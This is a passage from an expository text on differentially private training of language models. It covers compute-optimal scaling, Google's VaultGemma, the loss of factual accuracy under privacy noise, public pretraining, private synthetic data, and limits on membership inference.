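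The assumption isn't quite right. In one test of the smallest model, with the same noise-batch ratio and number of steps, batches of 128 sequences gave a loss of 3.59 and batches of 8,192 gave 4.06. McKenna and colleagues ruled out a badly tuned learning rate and looked for bugs, but couldn't explain the difference. However, batches of 2,048 and 8,192 behaved almost identically, and private training needs large batches anyway. The predictions also treat every pass over the data as if it brought new text, so they fit best when the unit of privacy is a person who supplies a lot of text rather than a single sequence that the algorithm uses repeatedly.

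### Smaller models, larger batches

For a given amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best non-private model has about 10 billion.

The computing saved by using a smaller model goes into processing more text. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per parameter. For private training with ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues find that the best ratio is typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter.

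Good settings save a lot of computing. McKenna and colleagues compared their recommended settings with three fixed designs that each used 10¹⁹ operations on a dataset of ten million sequences. One had 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295 sequences, close to what the ordinary rule recommends. It performed very badly at most values of ε. Another, which an expert in private training might choose, had only 4.5 million parameters and batches of about 283,000 sequences. The recommended settings matched the best of the three designs with a fifth of the computing, and matched the largest model with less than a hundredth.

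In ordinary training, more computing keeps lowering the loss. In private training, it eventually stops helping unless the dataset or ε also grows. This table gives the predicted loss at that point:

| Sequences in the dataset | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 16 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 6.65 | 5.60 | 4.63 |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 4.62 | 3.61 | 2.82 |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 2.81 | 2.15 | 1.66 |
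| 100 million | 2.26 | 1.66 | 1.32 | 1.23 |

With ten million sequences and ε = 1, using more than about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations barely improves the model. Raising ε to 4 makes this limit ten times higher and lowers the perplexity from about 42 to 17.

Over most of the table, ten times as much data makes up for an ε that is 16 times smaller. For example, the loss is 1.66 both with 10 million sequences at ε = 64 and with 100 million at ε = 4. An organisation with enough text can therefore offer much stronger privacy without a worse model, but one with 100,000 sequences gets a poor model even with the very weak guarantee of ε = 64.

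A guarantee as loose as ε = 1,000 gives no meaningful protection against membership inference. Even at that setting, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than like the ratio without privacy.

McKenna and colleagues estimate that efficiently training a model with a billion parameters might take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10, and 10²³ operations. They extrapolated this from their own experiments, in which they trained only BERT models on one dataset.

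### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a private model with a billion parameters from its Gemma family of open models. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for all of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text.

The training data was a mixture of 13 trillion tokens that Google had assembled for Gemma 2, an earlier generation. The engineers cut it into sequences of only 1,024 tokens to free up computing for larger batches. Training took 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per batch. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so the noise-batch ratio was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. The final loss came within 1% of the prediction from a refined version of the scaling law, which is good evidence that the method works beyond BERT.

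These settings imply that VaultGemma processed about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter. By the formula above, that took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the same amount of computation could train a model with about 50 billion parameters. Comparing VaultGemma with other models of its size therefore leaves out a large part of the loss due to privacy.

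The unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens. A long document spans several sequences, and several short documents can share one. Some documents also appear up to seven times in the mixture, and each copy counts as a separate unit. By group privacy, ε rises from 2 for a sequence that appears once to 14 for one that appears seven times.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, that the model essentially doesn't know a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can usually learn facts that appear in many. "Essentially" slightly overstates the formal guarantee, since ε = 2 lets one sequence change the probability of an answer by a factor of up to 7.4, but Google found no sign in its tests that the model could reproduce its training text.

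The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of the same size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Task | Random guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | School science | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
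| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical tasks | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SocialIQA | Social situations | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia, with no options to choose from | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma scores below the non-private Gemma 3 on every test. The gap is 3 points on SocialIQA, 22 on HellaSwag and 29 on TriviaQA, where Gemma 3 gets more than three times as many answers right. TriviaQA depends most on knowing particular facts, many of which appear rarely in text, so a large loss there fits the long-tail argument. VaultGemma also does poorly on some tests where the gap is small. Its BoolQ score is about 62%, the same as answering "yes" to every question, and its ARC-Challenge score is barely better than guessing.

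Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the gap was closer to six years. VaultGemma does better than GPT-2 on trivia and clearly worse on HellaSwag. GPT-2's reported score on ARC-Challenge is higher than Gemma 3's, which is hard to believe and may be an error. "About as useful" is fair for these tests as a group, but a comparison in years doesn't isolate the effect of privacy, because VaultGemma's newer training data and methods made up for some of the performance lost to noise.

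On VaultGemma's model card, Google says that, to its knowledge, the model was the largest and best-performing open language model with private pretraining at the time of release. A larger or better successor is hard to find. In June 2026, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) still presented VaultGemma as the proof that differential privacy works at production scale. In November 2026, *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) used it as its example of a privately pretrained model.

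### Fewer correct facts

Multiple-choice benchmarks are a poor guide to what a model writes when it has to produce facts itself. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) gave models the title of a Wikipedia article and had them write the article. They scored the results with FactScore, in which another language model splits the text into small claims and checks each one against the real article. The score is the percentage of claims that the real article supports.

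They used 124 articles about AI, mostly on products and models that didn't exist before 2020, along with 231 science articles created on Wikipedia after 2020 and 250 older articles on random subjects.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 2B | 49.6 | 51.4 | 29.3 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
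| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma is 8.7 points behind Gemma 3 on the AI articles and 10.9 points behind on the science articles. It easily beats GPT-2 on the AI articles, but those cover products that appeared after GPT-2 was trained. The two are practically equal on the science articles, even though VaultGemma's training data probably included those articles and GPT-2's couldn't have.

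### Is privacy the cause?

None of these models is an exact non-private version of VaultGemma. Gemma 3 1B has about the same number of parameters but a different data mixture, while Gemma 2 2B has the same mixture but is about twice as large, so either comparison alone could be misleading.

Private training is the most likely cause of most of VaultGemma's deficit. The three non-private Gemma models differ in size, data and generation, but they score within 3 points of each other on every set of articles. VaultGemma scores below the lowest of them by 6.2 points on the AI articles, 10.8 on the science articles and 4.6 on the older articles. Differences in size and data on this scale therefore don't seem large enough to explain the deficit.

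However, "private training" involves several changes. Besides adding noise, Google clipped the gradients, used very large batches and shortened the sequences. Separating these effects would require training the same model on the same data with the same settings but without the noise, and then again without clipping. Ramesh and colleagues say they couldn't feasibly run matched pretraining experiments at the scale required.

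Such controls are practical for fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a smaller dataset. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares ordinary training, training with clipping only, and training with clipping and noise, keeping the batch size, learning rate and number of passes over the data the same for each model.

### Learning new facts by private fine-tuning

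Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned a model themselves, which removes differences in model size and data. They started from GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters. Its training data is public and ends in 2020, so they could be sure it didn't include the new articles. They fine-tuned the model on the AI and science articles mixed with 20,000 other Wikipedia articles, but not on the 250 older articles in the test.

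| GPT-J | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 | 29.7 |
| Fine-tuned without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 | 29.5 |
| Fine-tuned with ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 | 30.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score on the AI articles by 4.8 points. With ε = 16 the gain was only 0.9 points, and with ε = 8 the model scored slightly lower than before, though that difference may be due to chance. On science, private fine-tuning kept a little over a third of the gain. The scores on the older articles hardly changed, so the noise interfered with learning new facts but didn't noticeably damage what the model already knew.

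The differences are a few points on a noisy scale. Most are statistically significant, but for the AI articles at ε = 16 the result depends on the test. The training settings also differed: the non-private model made 15 passes over the data in batches of 8, and the private ones made 20 passes in batches of 4,096. Private training needs large batches, but these differences mean that the gap doesn't measure the effect of noise alone. The paper also describes the unit of privacy in two ways, as a sequence of 512 tokens and as a whole document. A document can contain several sequences, so the same ε would give a different level of protection depending on the unit.

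Since a language model did the scoring, Ramesh and colleagues asked five graduate students in computer science to check a sample of claims about AI. The sample covered 15 topics on which both the non-private model and the private model with ε = 16 had scored at least 50%. The students found support in the source article for 54% of the non-private model's claims but only 32% of the private model's. This gap is much larger than the one in the automatic scores. Agreement between the students and the automatic scorer was only fair to moderate, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

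When the private models hadn't learned a fact, they tended to make a false claim rather than write something vague or leave it out. Their articles were only slightly shorter than the non-private model's, at about 80 words compared with 87. When the title was "AlphaEvolve", an AI system from Google DeepMind that designs algorithms, both private models described a video game, and the one with ε = 16 described a first-person shooter. The non-private model correctly described AlphaEvolve as a scientific tool, but wrongly said it was for generating molecular structures.

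The private models often repeated the same false claims when they wrote about a topic several times. Among claims about AI that appeared in more than one version of an article, the non-private model produced about one supported claim for every two unsupported ones, and the model with ε = 8 produced one for every three. Further training might reduce the problem if it could teach private models to admit uncertainty, but Ramesh and colleagues did not test this.

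### What perplexity hides

Perplexity alone may not reveal this loss. Lower perplexity is normally better, and on many science topics the model with ε = 16 had lower perplexity than the non-private model, but its average FactScore was lower.

Perplexity averages over every token, and most tokens carry no facts. Suppose one token in a 20-token sentence states the key fact, such as the year of a discovery. One model gives the correct year a probability of 90% and each of the other 19 tokens 50%, so its perplexity on the sentence is 1.94. Another model gives the correct year only 5% but each of the other tokens 58%, so its perplexity is 1.95. The second model will almost always get the year wrong, but its perplexity is nearly the same because it is a bit better at grammar and common phrases.

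Perplexity also rises sharply when a model gives the correct token a very low probability. A model that spreads its probability over many tokens avoids the largest increases, so it can have a good perplexity even if it seldom ranks the right fact first.

The scaling laws have the same limitation because they predict cross-entropy loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Of two private models with the same predicted loss, one may still answer far fewer factual questions correctly. So although the prediction of VaultGemma's loss was accurate to within 1%, that doesn't show how well anyone could have predicted its score on TriviaQA.

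### Flatter predictions

To explain the false claims, Ramesh and colleagues examined the probabilities that the fine-tuned models gave to the next token. They counted the fewest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. The count is 1 if a model gives one token a probability of 95%, and 18 if it gives 20 tokens 5% each. The count was higher for the private models than for the non-private one, and it rose as ε fell.

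Flatter predictions aren't necessarily less accurate. On text from GPT-J's original training data, the private models' predictions were also flatter, but their most likely tokens remained fairly similar to those of the non-private model, and they produced no more false claims than before. On the new articles, the most likely tokens overlapped less, and the probability seems to have moved to wrong tokens.

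Ramesh and colleagues built a model so simple that they knew every true statement in its world, to see how this can happen. Each statement names a person, a food and a place, and 2,000 of the 25,000 possible combinations are true. The model learns from 200 examples by counting which word follows which. The researchers added Laplace noise to every count and replaced negative results with zero. The more noise they added, the more false statements the model produced.

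Suppose that in the training data one food follows a certain name eight times and the other 24 foods never do. Without noise, the model always picks the right food. Laplace noise with b = 3 is positive half the time, with an average of 3 when it is, so if negative counts are set to zero, each of the 24 zeros becomes 1.5 on average. Each wrong food is still unlikely, but together their counts add up to about 36, compared with about 8 for the right food, whose probability falls from 100% to roughly 20%.

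Even a non-private model can't avoid false statements entirely. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved in 2024 that if a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, its rate of false statements is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training set. A model can do better only if its probabilities differ from those frequencies in a helpful way. Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns did this by giving extra weight to some of the training facts, which reduced false statements by up to 40%. Privacy noise also makes the probabilities inaccurate, but it shifts some probability to statements that never appeared in the data.

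### How often must a fact appear?

Differential privacy is supposed to hide rare facts but let a model learn common ones. To find out how common a fact has to be for a model to learn it, Ramesh and colleagues invented facts, such as the capitals and currencies of countries that don't exist, and trained GPT-2 on them. Each fact appeared 1, 3, 7, 15, 30 or 60 times in each of 15 passes over the data, with five facts at each frequency. They counted a frequency as high enough if the model gave the right answers an average probability of at least 50%.

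Without noise, the pretrained version of GPT-2 learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, facts had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 and ε = 6, it learned none of the facts, even those that appeared 60 times per pass. The threshold at ε = 1,311 is uncertain because the paper gives it as both 7 and 30 appearances per pass. GPT-2 did worse when it started from random parameters, as it would in pretraining. It needed 30 appearances per pass at ε = 1,311 and learned none of the facts at any smaller ε tested.

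Differential privacy doesn't require such a poor result. If a fact appears in 60 records, group privacy at ε = 13 allows the probability of an answer to change by a factor of up to e^780, which is effectively no limit. The failure comes from using DP-SGD on a tiny dataset, with about 580 training sentences and batches of 64. At ε = 13, the experiment's noise-batch ratio was about 0.011, roughly 9,000 times VaultGemma's. That much noise can disrupt everything in the model, including its ability to learn facts that the privacy guarantee allows.

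We therefore can't apply the thresholds to a model that trains on trillions of tokens. VaultGemma has a stricter guarantee, ε = 2, yet it answers 11% of the trivia questions correctly and contains far more information about recent AI products than GPT-2 does. But the small experiment may be closer to what a hospital or law firm would face if it used DP-SGD to train a model on a few thousand of its own documents.

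## Can public data avoid the loss?

The constant rule in the hospital example was wrong about half the patients because nobody used knowledge of the disease to choose it. A model that ignores the private data can do much better if someone has trained it on other data. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images from the internet, correctly classifies 96.2% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and aeroplanes. It never trained on CIFAR-10, so it satisfies differential privacy with ε = δ = 0 for that dataset, as Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini point out in *Position* (2022).

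This doesn't contradict the proof that an algorithm with ε = 0 can't learn from private data. CLIP learned from public pictures, so, like the doctor who already knew which world the hospital was in, it had its knowledge before any private data was used.

Most organisations want a model to learn from their own records as well as from public data. They usually start with a model pretrained on public data without noise and fine-tune it on their private records with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data.

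### Less to learn under noise

Suppose a hospital has 50,000 X-rays, and a network trained on public images turns each one into a list of 1,000 features, such as edges, textures and shapes. The hospital can keep the network fixed and train only a new last layer, a logistic regression on these features. Mehta, Krichene and colleagues (2023) study this kind of training in *Differentially Private Image Classification from Features*.

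Logistic regression has a convex loss, so the error bounds that fail for whole networks apply here. At ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, and leaving out constants, privacy adds about 0.002 to the error with 1,000 parameters. For a convex model with a million parameters, it would add 0.07. The limited number of X-rays adds about 0.004 in both cases, so privacy adds less error than the limited data does for the small model but much more for the large one.

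The disadvantage is that the features are fixed. If the public network never learned to represent the faint shadow that marks a disease, the last layer can't use it, however many X-rays the hospital has.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) allows changes throughout the network but restricts their form. It writes the change to each table of weights as the product of two thin tables. For a 1,024 by 1,024 table and a thickness of 16, this takes 32,768 numbers instead of about a million, so the noise vector is between five and six times shorter.

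Private fine-tuning can also work when it changes every parameter. Near a good model, noise with variance s² in each parameter raises the loss by about ½s² times the sum of the loss's curvatures in all directions. With a million parameters and s = 0.01, the loss rises by 50 if the curvature is 1 in every direction, but by only 0.005 if the curvature is 1 in 100 directions and zero in the rest. The usual explanation for the success of private fine-tuning is that a pretrained model is closer to the second case, because it has already learned most of what it needs. It also starts closer to its goal, so it needs fewer training steps, and with fewer steps, each one needs less noise for the same ε.

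### Results on standard benchmarks

Two papers from 2022 made this approach popular. Soham De and colleagues pretrained image networks on JFT, Google's collection of 4 billion web images, and privately fine-tuned them on ImageNet. Xuechen Li and colleagues, including Tramèr, privately fine-tuned language models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. Text suits the method because a model can learn from it without labels, by predicting missing or next words. *Differentially private deep learning can be effective with self-supervised models* notes that unlabeled text is usually cheap to obtain from the public domain.

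Pretraining on public images greatly improved the accuracy of private networks on ImageNet. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the best private networks without pretraining reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8, while non-private ones reached at least 86.7%. In 2023, Leonard Berrada and colleagues pretrained on 4 billion public images and reached 86.8% at ε = 1. De's results were comparable.

Better optimisers have since reduced the remaining loss. Adam, a common one, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Privacy noise makes all the gradients look large, so the steps become too short. *FIBER* (Dm, Do and colleagues, 2026) smooths the noisy gradients over time, calculates how much noise remains, and subtracts it from Adam's estimate of gradient size. Training takes about 1.8 times as long. The table shows its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures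 in 100 categories.

| ε | FIBER, from scratch | Standard private Adam, pretrained | FIBER, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.3% | 63.2% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 36.3% | 78.0% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 41.8% | 83.7% | 90.0% |
| 8 | 47.5% | 86.8% | 90.5% |

The pretrained network also has a different design from the one trained from scratch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. But the gap of 43 to 58 points is so large that the design probably doesn't explain most of it.

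On language tasks, FIBER with LoRA brings RoBERTa-large close to its non-private accuracy:

| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 6.7 | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 88.8% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 92.5% | 93.7% | 94.9% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 95.3% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 89.4% | 90.1% | 91.6% |

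Dm and colleagues tried 100 settings for each optimiser, task and value of ε. An organisation that did this with its own private records would have to count those trials towards its total ε.

The loss from private fine-tuning depends heavily on the starting model. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* compares private and ordinary fine-tuning on four measures scored from 0 to 1. At ε = 3, Gemma 2 2B loses between 0.04 and 0.13 on each, while the smaller LLaMA 3.2 1B loses between 0.15 and 0.50. Weakening the privacy guarantee to ε = 8 recovers no more than about 0.03 for either model, so choosing a better public model would have helped much more.

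### Do the benchmarks flatter the method?

These results are less impressive if the public model could already do most of the task. Tramèr and colleagues point out that ImageNet contains all ten CIFAR-10 categories. A network trained on ImageNet to recognise cats only needs to adjust to smaller pictures of them. JFT and ImageNet are so similar that researchers had to remove near-copies of ImageNet pictures from JFT before using it. These experiments treat JFT as "public" and ImageNet as "private", even though Google has never released JFT and anyone can download ImageNet.

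Text benchmarks have the same problem. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model must sort into positive and negative. It got 94.2% right with a simple prompt and 97.0% after ordinary training on 40,000 reviews. A private method can only score between roughly 94.2% and 97.0%, so even a poor one will look good.

Google Research's *Leveraging transfer learning for large scale differentially private image classification* gives the case for using ImageNet. The dataset is hard even without privacy, requires large models, and is available to other researchers, who can use it to simulate training on private data. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the experiments only illustrate a general method, but they worry that a higher score may come from a better public model rather than progress in private learning.

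Researchers have described two possible worlds. In "Transfermania", public data represents the sensitive tasks well, and private fine-tuning is nearly all we need. In "Privacyland", the sensitive tasks are unlike anything public. The performance of BASIC-L, a large image model trained on web data, is one sign of Privacyland. Without fine-tuning, the model got 85.7% on ImageNet but only 59.6% on PCam, a set of medical images. Its developers called the PCam score "just slightly above random guessing".

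However, later evidence from medicine favours Transfermania. Berrada and colleagues pretrained networks on general images, privately fine-tuned them on two collections of chest X-rays, and came close to the best non-private results. Tramèr and colleagues cite this as evidence against their own suspicion, but note that the experiment had no network trained privately from scratch for comparison, so it is unclear how much the public images helped.

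### Separating public knowledge from private learning

Liu and colleagues built a test whose answers can't have been in the public model's training data. They collected about 200,000 news articles published after Gemma 3 was trained and wrote questions about the events in them, such as who refereed a cricket match between India and Pakistan in September 2025. The main test has 560 questions, each with at least 200 articles that support the answer, so a private model should be able to learn these facts. Another language model grades the answers.

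This table gives the results for Gemma 3 4B when it trains directly on the articles.

| Model | Correct answers | Gain over the public model |
|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 14.1% | – |
| After private fine-tuning, ε = 10 | 21.3% | 7.1 points |
| After private fine-tuning, ε = 100 | 27.5% | 13.4 points |
| After non-private fine-tuning | 66.3% | 52.1 points |

At ε = 10, the private model gets about a third as many answers right as the non-private one, but it had two-thirds of that score before fine-tuning. Non-private fine-tuning on the articles added 52 points, while private fine-tuning added seven, or 14% of that gain. Even at ε = 100, an extremely loose privacy guarantee, the share is only 26%.

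As with the invented countries in the previous section, the privacy guarantee doesn't require such a large loss, because each fact appears in so many articles. But this dataset is too large for its size to explain the loss. Liu and colleagues suspect clipping is the cause, because the model assigns low probability to names and numbers, which therefore produce long gradients that clipping shortens.

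More repetition helps. On the 54 questions with at least 800 supporting articles, the public model scores 17%, private fine-tuning scores 31% at ε = 10 and 57% at ε = 100, and non-private fine-tuning scores 93%.

The results for chest X-rays and news articles needn't contradict each other. A network that can already represent shapes and textures may need only a small adjustment to classify X-rays. But a model couldn't learn who refereed that match from public text written before September 2025. So public pretraining helps most when the private task requires a new use of knowledge the model already has, and much less when the knowledge it needs is only in the private records.

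To show a real gain on private data unlike anything public, an experiment needs data that the public model hasn't seen and a task on which that model performs poorly. Non-private fine-tuning has to do well on the task, because otherwise a private method has nothing to learn. The private method's gain should be measured against the public model before fine-tuning. A network trained privately from scratch on the same records would show how much the public data contributed. The X-ray study and the news experiment both lack this last comparison.

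The data should also resemble what people want to protect. Hospital discharge summaries that researchers need approval to read are a better choice than film reviews, because they are less likely to appear in the training data of web-trained models. The test should also include facts that appear in only one record. If the model reliably learns those facts at a small ε, something is wrong with its privacy protection.

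### Private synthetic data

An organisation can also fine-tune a language model with DP-SGD, use it to generate artificial documents, and release those. By the post-processing property of differential privacy, the documents have the same guarantee as the model. Analysts can read them, combine them with other data and train any number of models on them without further privacy loss, whereas direct private training yields one model for one purpose.

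*How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) finds that this method gives the best synthetic text when there is enough private data and computing power. Another method, private evolution, needs less computing power and doesn't train the generator. It starts with random documents written by a public model, uses a noisy score to select those most like the private data, has the model rewrite them, and repeats.

Liu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B on several kinds of text and compared the results. One was Geminon, a set of articles about 600 imaginary creatures in which each tested fact appears about 200 times.

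| Test | No training | Private synthetic text, ε = 10 | Non-private synthetic text | Real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.5% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| IMDB reviews | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Scores in reviews of research papers | 51.3% | 55.4% | 57.9% | 61.9% |
| News | 14.1% | 19.6% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Geminon | 1.1% | 2.9% | 92.5% | 96.4% |

On Yelp, private synthetic text achieves 77% of the gain from real text. On the news questions it achieves 10%, and on Geminon 2%. (The paper's main text gives an even lower news score, 5.8%, but its detailed results give 19.6%.)

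Most of the knowledge is lost when the generator learns from the private data, before it writes anything. Non-private synthetic text works almost as well as the real articles, and direct private fine-tuning does only slightly better than private synthetic text on the news questions (21.3% against 19.6%) and no better on Geminon. Private evolution does worse still. With a smaller Gemma model, training on its documents gives a slightly lower score than no training, because the method can select only from what the public model can write. One of its news articles wrongly gave Taylor Swift's birthplace as Swansea.

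The lost facts are easy to miss because the documents still look right. The synthetic Geminon articles' score for similarity to the original text fell only from 0.83 without privacy to 0.73 at ε = 10, while correct answers fell from 92.5% to 2.9%. *Differentially-private text generation degrades output language quality* (2025) reports that the wording can suffer too.

Specialised text is especially difficult. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) tested four methods of generating private synthetic text on nine medical, financial and legal datasets at ε between 0.5 and 4, and none was best everywhere. In one task, a classifier that had to recognise the biological hallmarks of cancer in scientific text scored 71.7 after training on real text, 48.2 on synthetic text from a generator fine-tuned without privacy, and 11.6 when the generator had ε = 4. Always giving the most common answer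 scores 9.1. Training on text from a private diffusion model, which builds text by removing noise in steps, gave a score of about 17.

Newer methods are improving on this. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) reports that its method scored 24.9% on the ICLR26 dataset, compared with 20.1% for DP-SGD with LoRA and 13.3% for private evolution under the same privacy parameters.

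Synthetic data can also look better than it is because of what the generator learned in pretraining. If a strong model writes the text and a weak one trains on it, the weak model may improve by picking up what the strong model learned from public data. Liu and colleagues avoid this in the news and Geminon tests by using the same kind of model for both. Sun and colleagues found that the synthetic text was more realistic for datasets that overlapped more with the generator's pretraining data. When they deliberately exposed a generator to some of the "private" records beforehand, classifiers trained on its output improved by up to 3.4%.

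### Data that the guarantee leaves out

Overlap with the pretraining data is also a privacy problem, since ε doesn't cover anything the model learned before fine-tuning. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as private. A user called Peter W. types his name, and the model completes his phone number. The company can truthfully reply that the number came from a web page and not from his messages. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 had memorised his number.

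He had at least put the number online himself, for a particular purpose, but other people never chose to publish what a model learned about them. GPT-2's training data included the transcript of a private online conversation about politics, whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can do further harm with information that is already online, because it can spread facts that were previously hard to find, much as someone does by gathering a stranger's scattered details on one page. They also fear that people like Peter W. will lose trust in differential privacy, even where it protects all the data, as in a census. Explaining the guarantee better might help, but people already find it hard to understand, and they would also have to know which of their data counts as public.

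I think their argument is strongest against the label.

Sinha describes Google's practice more exactly, defining the goal as protecting specific fine-tuning datasets from extraction. A company that states its guarantee this way isn't misleading anyone, but the guarantee doesn't protect Peter W.

Developers could instead pretrain on carefully selected sources such as Wikipedia, or on text whose authors have agreed to its use. Tramèr and colleagues say it is an open question whether such data would work as well as a huge, unfiltered collection. Developers could also make the pretraining private, for example by starting from VaultGemma and fine-tuning it with DP-SGD, so that both stages have a guarantee. But they would begin with a weaker model, and a phone number that appears on many pages would still get less protection.

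The last objection is that choosing a large public model can protect the people in the training set at the expense of the people who use the finished model. The best public models are often too large for a phone or laptop, so users have to send their own messages or medical questions to a company's server. A smaller model without private training could run on their devices, but might reveal its training data. Encryption that lets a server compute on data it can't read would keep the users' data private, but Tramèr and colleagues judged it several orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

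They later added that developers had become much more interested in small, capable models that run on users' devices. Such models are already good enough for some tasks. RoBERTa-large, which came within about two points of its non-private accuracy at ε = 1, has roughly 355 million parameters and needs about 1.4 gigabytes of memory, so an ordinary laptop can run it.

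## How much protection does a given epsilon buy, and how is its value chosen?

Private fine-tuning at ε = 1 lowered RoBERTa-large's accuracy by about two points, and private pretraining at ε = 2 lowered VaultGemma's by far more. Whether such losses are worthwhile depends on how much protection the people in the data get. The usual measure of that protection is a limit on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in the training set.

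### A guessing game about one record

Suppose a hospital trains a model only on patients who have a particular disease. Anyone who can tell that a man's record was in the training set then knows he has the disease, even if the model never reveals any of his readings.

An attacker who has the man's record examines the model and answers "in" or "out". The true positive rate is the probability of answering "in" when the record was in the training set, and the false positive rate is the probability of giving the same answer when it wasn't. Any attack amounts to choosing the set of models for which the answer will be "in", and differential privacy limits the probability of every set of models. So for every attack,

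true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ.

If ε = 1 and δ is negligible, an attacker with a false positive rate of 1% can have a true positive rate of at most 2.7%. The same reasoning applied to the answer "out" gives

1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε · (1 − true positive rate) + δ.

Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the record goes in. The attacker's chance of being right, a, is the average of the two left-hand sides. The chance of being wrong, 1 − a, is the average of the false positive rate and 1 minus the true positive rate. Adding the inequalities and halving the result gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ, so when δ is negligible

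a ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

An attacker who starts with a suspicion instead of even odds can multiply their starting odds by at most e^ε. The table gives the limits that follow from ε alone.

| ε | An even-odds guess is right at most | A 10% suspicion can rise to | True positives at 1% false positives, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 10.9% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.2% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 45.1% | 7.4% |
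| 4 | 98.2% | 85.8% | 54.6% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.1, the attacker does hardly better than a coin toss, but at ε = 8 the guarantee allows the attacker to be nearly certain. On his blog, *Ted is writing things*, Desfontaines calculates that an attacker with a 10% suspicion can become more than 99% sure at ε = 7, but notes that values this large are fairly common in real deployments.

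### The whole privacy curve

These limits are often much too pessimistic because they use only one pair of ε and δ. The same algorithm satisfies the definition for many pairs, and a larger δ allows a smaller ε. Together the pairs form a privacy curve, which gives a tighter limit on how well attacks can succeed than any single pair does.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an image classifier with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on that pair alone, the true positive rate of an attacker with a false positive rate of 10% could be above 99.9%. The full curve shows that it can't exceed 61%. ε has to be as high as 8 to cover extremely revealing outputs, but these occur only a few times in 100,000 training runs, and the other outputs reveal much less.

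For many runs of DP-SGD, a single number, μ, describes the whole curve almost perfectly. The attacker's task is about as hard as seeing one draw from a normal distribution with variance 1 and guessing whether its mean is 0 (the record was out) or μ (the record was in). If the two are equally likely, the best strategy is to guess "in" whenever the draw is above μ/2. This guess is right with probability Φ(μ/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. The table uses Gomez and colleagues' conversions for Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵.

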